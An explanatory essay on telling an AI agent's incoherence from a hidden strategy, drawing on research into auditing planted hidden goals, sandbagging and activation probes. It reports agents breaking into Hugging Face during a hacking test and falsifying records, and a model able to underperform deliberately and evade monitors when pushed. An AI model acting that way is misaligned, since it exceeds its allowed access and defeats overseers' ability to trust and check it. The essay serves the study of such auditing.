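Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while its successor has a capability of 100 and applies only 30%. Their effective capabilities are

10 × 0.9 = 9 and 100 × 0.3 = 30.

The successor is much less coherent than the older system but more than three times as effective. It would become the less effective of the two only if its coherent share fell below 9%. Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers can and should determine by experiment whether effective capability rises or falls.

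Influence is easier to test than coherence, because an observer can count money, customers or machines without deciding what the agent wants. A prediction that more capable systems will gain more influence can also turn out to be false. On Vending-Bench, for example, GPT-4o finished with less money on average than GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. This is weak evidence against that prediction, since only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs increased its net worth.

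In the formula, an effective capability of 30 could come from a capability of 100 applied 30% coherently or from a capability of 30 applied with perfect coherence, so we can no longer tell from the result how coherent the system is. A government, for example, can pass the test for influence without having a single consistent goal. One department may pay farmers to drain marshes while another pays them to restore the marshes, yet the government may have enormous influence and both departments may get bigger budgets every year.

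Someone who argues that an AI system is dangerous because it achieves a lot doesn't need the hidden-strategy defense, since their argument doesn't depend on whether the system's odd behavior was part of a strategy. But they can't then use its influence to show that it is coherent, or argue that it will seek control of everything because it has one consistent goal. They need a separate reason to think that its influence will harm people.

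The reasoning may also be circular. The commenter who wrote the amoeba parody asked how anyone could estimate an agent's power without already including its difficulty in being coherent. Suppose an evaluator measures capability by how many tasks a system completes, and the less coherent successor scores 30. Its confusion has already lowered that score. If he then multiplies the score by 0.3 to account for incoherence, he counts the confusion twice, gets 9, and wrongly concludes that the successor is no more effective than the older system.

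If an evaluator judges how powerful a system is by how much it gets done, the claim that more powerful systems get more done is true by definition. The evaluator could avoid this by measuring capability separately from success. Sohl-Dickstein suggests using the amount of computing power used to train a model, or its number of parameters, as a stand-in for intelligence. These measures are crude, but they don't depend on how well the model performs, so the evaluator could use them to test whether success rises as models get larger.

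### Strategies that gather nothing visible

A defender may reply that a patient agent won't collect money yet, or that a careful one will hide it. Both are possible. A bookkeeper who plans to rob her employer might turn down a bonus, work late and return a lost wallet, because she wants the password to the main account. An observer who watched only her bank balance would think she was gaining nothing.

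An AI agent with a hidden strategy may be gaining trust, which an observer can look for. The observer could check which files the agent can open, how much it can spend without approval, and whether anyone still reviews its work. Someone defending the hidden-strategy explanation should say beforehand which of these will show increased trust. If none does, and the defender answers that the agent is gathering something nobody can recognize, the explanation no longer predicts anything.

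Allowing for concealment also weakens any evidence in the defender's favor. Suppose he first says that a strategic agent has a 70% chance of visibly gaining resources within a year, and that an agent without a strategy has a 30% chance. If he starts at even odds, seeing a gain should raise his probability of a strategy to 70%, and seeing none should lower it to 30%. If he now says that a strategic agent would probably hide its gains, so that the chance of seeing any is only 35%, then seeing none lowers the probability only to about 48%, but seeing a gain raises it only to about 54%. A growing bank account is then only weak evidence that the agent had a strategy.

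## Evidence from reasoning records and internal states

Behavioral tests can't expose an agent that feigns incoherence well until the pretense has served its purpose. Before then, the agent loses on purpose, makes its occasional sabotage look like random error, and avoids collecting anything people would notice, so its record looks the same as an incompetent agent's.

Suppose two bookkeeping agents make the same mistakes for a year. When they get access to the main account, one empties it and the other goes on making mistakes. Each agent is a program with weights (numbers set during training) and perhaps some notes saved from earlier work. If their weights, notes and circumstances had all been the same, both agents would have had the same chance of emptying the account. If one was planning the theft all year and the other wasn't, their weights or notes must have differed during that year.

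An agent that fails a test on purpose also has to do more than one that fails by mistake. It has to recognize a good occasion for failing, keep track of its goal, and choose a wrong answer that looks genuine. It may well have worked out the right answer too. An auditor can look for signs of this in the agent's written reasoning or in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. KataGo's estimates of its winning chances, for example, were high in games it was about to lose, which suggests that it was not losing on purpose.

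A model with a hidden plan would differ internally from one without it, so an auditor can look for that difference now, even if the plan won't achieve its goal for years. But the difference may be spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The value of an internal search as evidence depends on how often such searches find a plan when one exists.

### Searching for planted goals

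Researchers can test whether people can detect a model's hidden goal by giving a model a goal, training it to hide the goal, and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

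*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies something closer to feigned incoherence, because sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models without access to their internals was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. The study had only ten test models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide a detection rate. The team tried several promising methods, including some that examine activations, only after learning which models were sandbagging, so these methods may look better than they would in a blind search.

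*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies flatter every user, for example, and others subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior using either examples of it or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It gave ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was right.

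The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool. This tool had another model write many varied passages, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type of target to 51.3% on the easiest.

Tools that examine or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools, but they sometimes helped. The auditor discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. None of the activation tools helped it discover that another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

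### False alarms

These success rates don't measure how often the auditor would report a planted behavior in a model that had none. The auditor was told that every model had a planted behavior and had to make ten guesses, so it would presumably have made ten guesses about an ordinary model too. One of the internal tools, which altered activations to make the models more honest, often caused them to report faults they didn't have.

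In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried to expose a suspect model by training a second model, the student, to imitate its answers to everyday questions. They hoped the student would pick up the hidden behavior more readily than the habit of concealing it. They also checked for false alarms. Using 14 of the *AuditBench* models, they asked questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" With the instructions that pressed hardest for disclosure, the original models confessed 22% of the time on average. Their students confessed 65% of the time at the most revealing point in their training.

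To see whether the method itself produces false confessions, the team also trained a student on a model with no planted behavior. This student falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviors. For the other two, the rate was 16.5%, mostly because a model pressed to name a goal will often make one up, such as keeping users engaged.

The judge who counted these confessions knew which behavior to look for. A real auditor wouldn't, so the team also gave a few answers at a time to an AI auditor that didn't know the behavior. Given three answers, this auditor identified at least the general topic for 78% of the students and 38% of the original models.

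An accusation tells us little if the auditor accuses innocent models nearly as often as guilty ones. Suppose we think a model is as likely as not to have a hidden goal, and an auditor accuses every model that has one and 90% of those that don't. After an accusation, the probability is still only

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

To support the hidden-strategy explanation, an auditor needs to name the agent's goal, not just report that something is wrong. Others can then test whether that goal predicts what the agent does next.

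### Planted goals and goals that arise by themselves

An experiment with a planted goal shows that a model can have a goal it doesn't disclose, and that auditors can sometimes find it. Because the researchers know what the goal is, they can count how often auditors identify it correctly. The experiment doesn't show that any model has acquired a hidden goal without anyone planting it.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely, and so might also be harder to find.

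Auditors of planted goals may also know which prompts bring the goal out. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models three odd objectives, including promoting a made-up dessert called Lunaria Mousse and defending Ptolemy's theory of the planets. A search of the activations ranked a feature matching the planted objective first in all six runs, across two model families. But the search compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, and in the first group the model was already recommending the mousse. When an agent books two flights and cancels both, auditors don't know whether it has a plan or which prompts would bring one out.

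Most models with planted goals conceal them in a simple way. A model can learn not to confess without recognizing that it is being tested, but to feign incoherence it must judge when to fail. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably evades audits by strategy. We therefore don't know how often audits would detect an agent that strategically feigns incoherence.

### Goal-directedness in activations

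An auditor who can't identify a system's goal might still be able to tell whether it is pursuing one. Xu and Rivera tried this in 2024 with LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained some copies on math problems with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution, and others with feedback on one random token. They reasoned that an agent rewarded only occasionally has to look further ahead, so the second kind of training should produce more goal-directed behavior.

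Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, and tested it on copies trained on a different set of math problems. The classifier rated the copies trained on one token as most likely to have had sparse feedback, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the copies trained on every token and call the results preliminary.

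Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, question the inference from sparse feedback to goals. The classifier detects how a model was trained, but that doesn't show whether the model has goals. To show that the classifier detects goals, researchers would have to test it on systems that were trained with the same kind of feedback but differed in how consistently they pursued a goal.

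Later work looks for the parts of a particular plan in a model's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls to reach a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations. The probes recovered a rough map, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. After the agent had reasoned in writing, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next move.

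Reasoning records and internal states could help distinguish a mistake from a strategy. For example, an agent might turn left when the goal is on the right. If its internal map puts the goal on the left, the turn was a mistake. If the map is correct and the agent still plans to go left, the turn needs another explanation, which could be a hidden strategy.

In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it toward the key. An outside observer might suspect a hidden interest in keys, but an auditor with good probes could check whether the agent expected to need the key for a door. However, a 20-billion-parameter model moving openly toward a square it was told to reach is much easier to audit than one hiding its destination.

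Other tools describe activations in ordinary English, which could help find a secret plan. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one of them. In all 320 comparisons, its descriptions fit the right activation better than descriptions taken from other conversations. But when the competing description differed only by one false claim, the true description fit better just 60.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and with 35 cases the standard error was 6.7 points, so the tool may have done little better than guessing.

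Such a tool might correctly report that an agent is thinking about copper but fail to reliably distinguish "it plans to buy" from "it plans to sell". The false claims in the test were about the conversation's contents, which anyone can check by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what a model plans or intends, the kind an auditor of hidden strategies cares about.

### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

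In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly because they wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had at first given a more obvious motive, stealing the test's solutions.

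METR based this on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. It had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
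| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one primary motive per agent, the analysis listed the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

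The agents' behavior would have been very puzzling from outside, because they had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for and seemed to have no reason to attack anyone. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, when in fact OpenAI had not set up any such check. Their plan was a mistake, but it makes sense once we know about the false belief, as the hidden-strategy defense would suggest.

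Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own results so that other agents could learn something. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A test that scored each agent separately would have counted this as an ordinary failure. But METR also found that agents often had no clear account of how the break-in would help them and joined in the broad hope of finding something interesting, so a defender who attributed a detailed plan to every agent would have been wrong.

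METR cautioned that it did not have time to check the labels behind these findings in detail. The AI labelers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The labelers often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained some records that the agents had falsified, though METR noticed only small-scale tests of this.

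The finding that most agents were interested in the scorer is therefore more reliable than the split between 60% and 30%. Both the private reasoning and the messages support it, and it would hold even if many labels were wrong. METR did not investigate how these motives arose during training, although The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations of incidents like this one to cover that question.

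### Reasoning that leaves out the motive

METR could infer the agents' motives because the agents wrote so much about them. Newer models may write less about theirs. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to incriminate itself there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks.

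These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and it saw no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. But if a model could leave a plan out of its written reasoning, the absence of a plan there is weaker evidence that it has none. OpenAI says the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning.

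An agent's written reasoning can also give the wrong motive, but an evaluator can test the stated reason. If an agent writes that it canceled a flight because the fare might drop, the evaluator can repeatedly restart it from that point with the sentence changed to say that the fare is fixed. If the agent cancels just as often, the fare probably wasn't the reason.

### The value of a failed search

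When auditors find no plan, a defender can say they missed one. How plausible this is depends on how often the auditors would have found a plan if there had been one.

Suppose we start with an even chance that an agent has a hidden plan. The auditors' method detects 75% of such plans and never raises a false alarm. If there is a plan, they have a 25% chance of finding nothing, and if there isn't, they are certain to find nothing. After an empty search, the probability of a plan is

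(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.20.

The search has lowered the probability from 50% to 20%, which is a substantial change but hardly a refutation. Other rates give different results, again starting from an even chance:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a plan after an empty search | Chance of a plan after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 33% | 60% |
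| 22% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

The last row uses roughly the success rate on the hardest *AuditBench* models. At that rate, an empty search should hardly change anyone's mind.

The 75% figure matches the experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. Their result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. If a search found nothing, a 50% chance that the model had a hidden goal would fall to about 45% at the lowest of those rates and to 1% or less at the highest. All four teams also examined the same model, so their success may be weak evidence about detecting other goals.

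Searching again helps only if the second search could find what the first one missed. If each search independently has a 75% chance of finding a plan, two empty searches lower the probability that a plan exists from 50% to about 6%. A method that always finds three of four equally likely kinds of plan, and never finds the fourth, also detects 75% of plans. But after one empty search lowers the probability to 20%, repeating the search doesn't lower it further, because only the fourth kind could remain.

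*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents such a blind spot in models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If their training includes activations from a model that is keeping a secret word, they can become unable to read particular concepts instead of getting better at finding them. An auditor should therefore use methods that fail in different ways, and test each one on planted goals similar to the hidden goal the defender proposes.

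A defender may say that no method could detect the hidden plan. An empty search would then leave the probability of a plan at its starting value of 50%, but the defender would still need some other reason for choosing that value.
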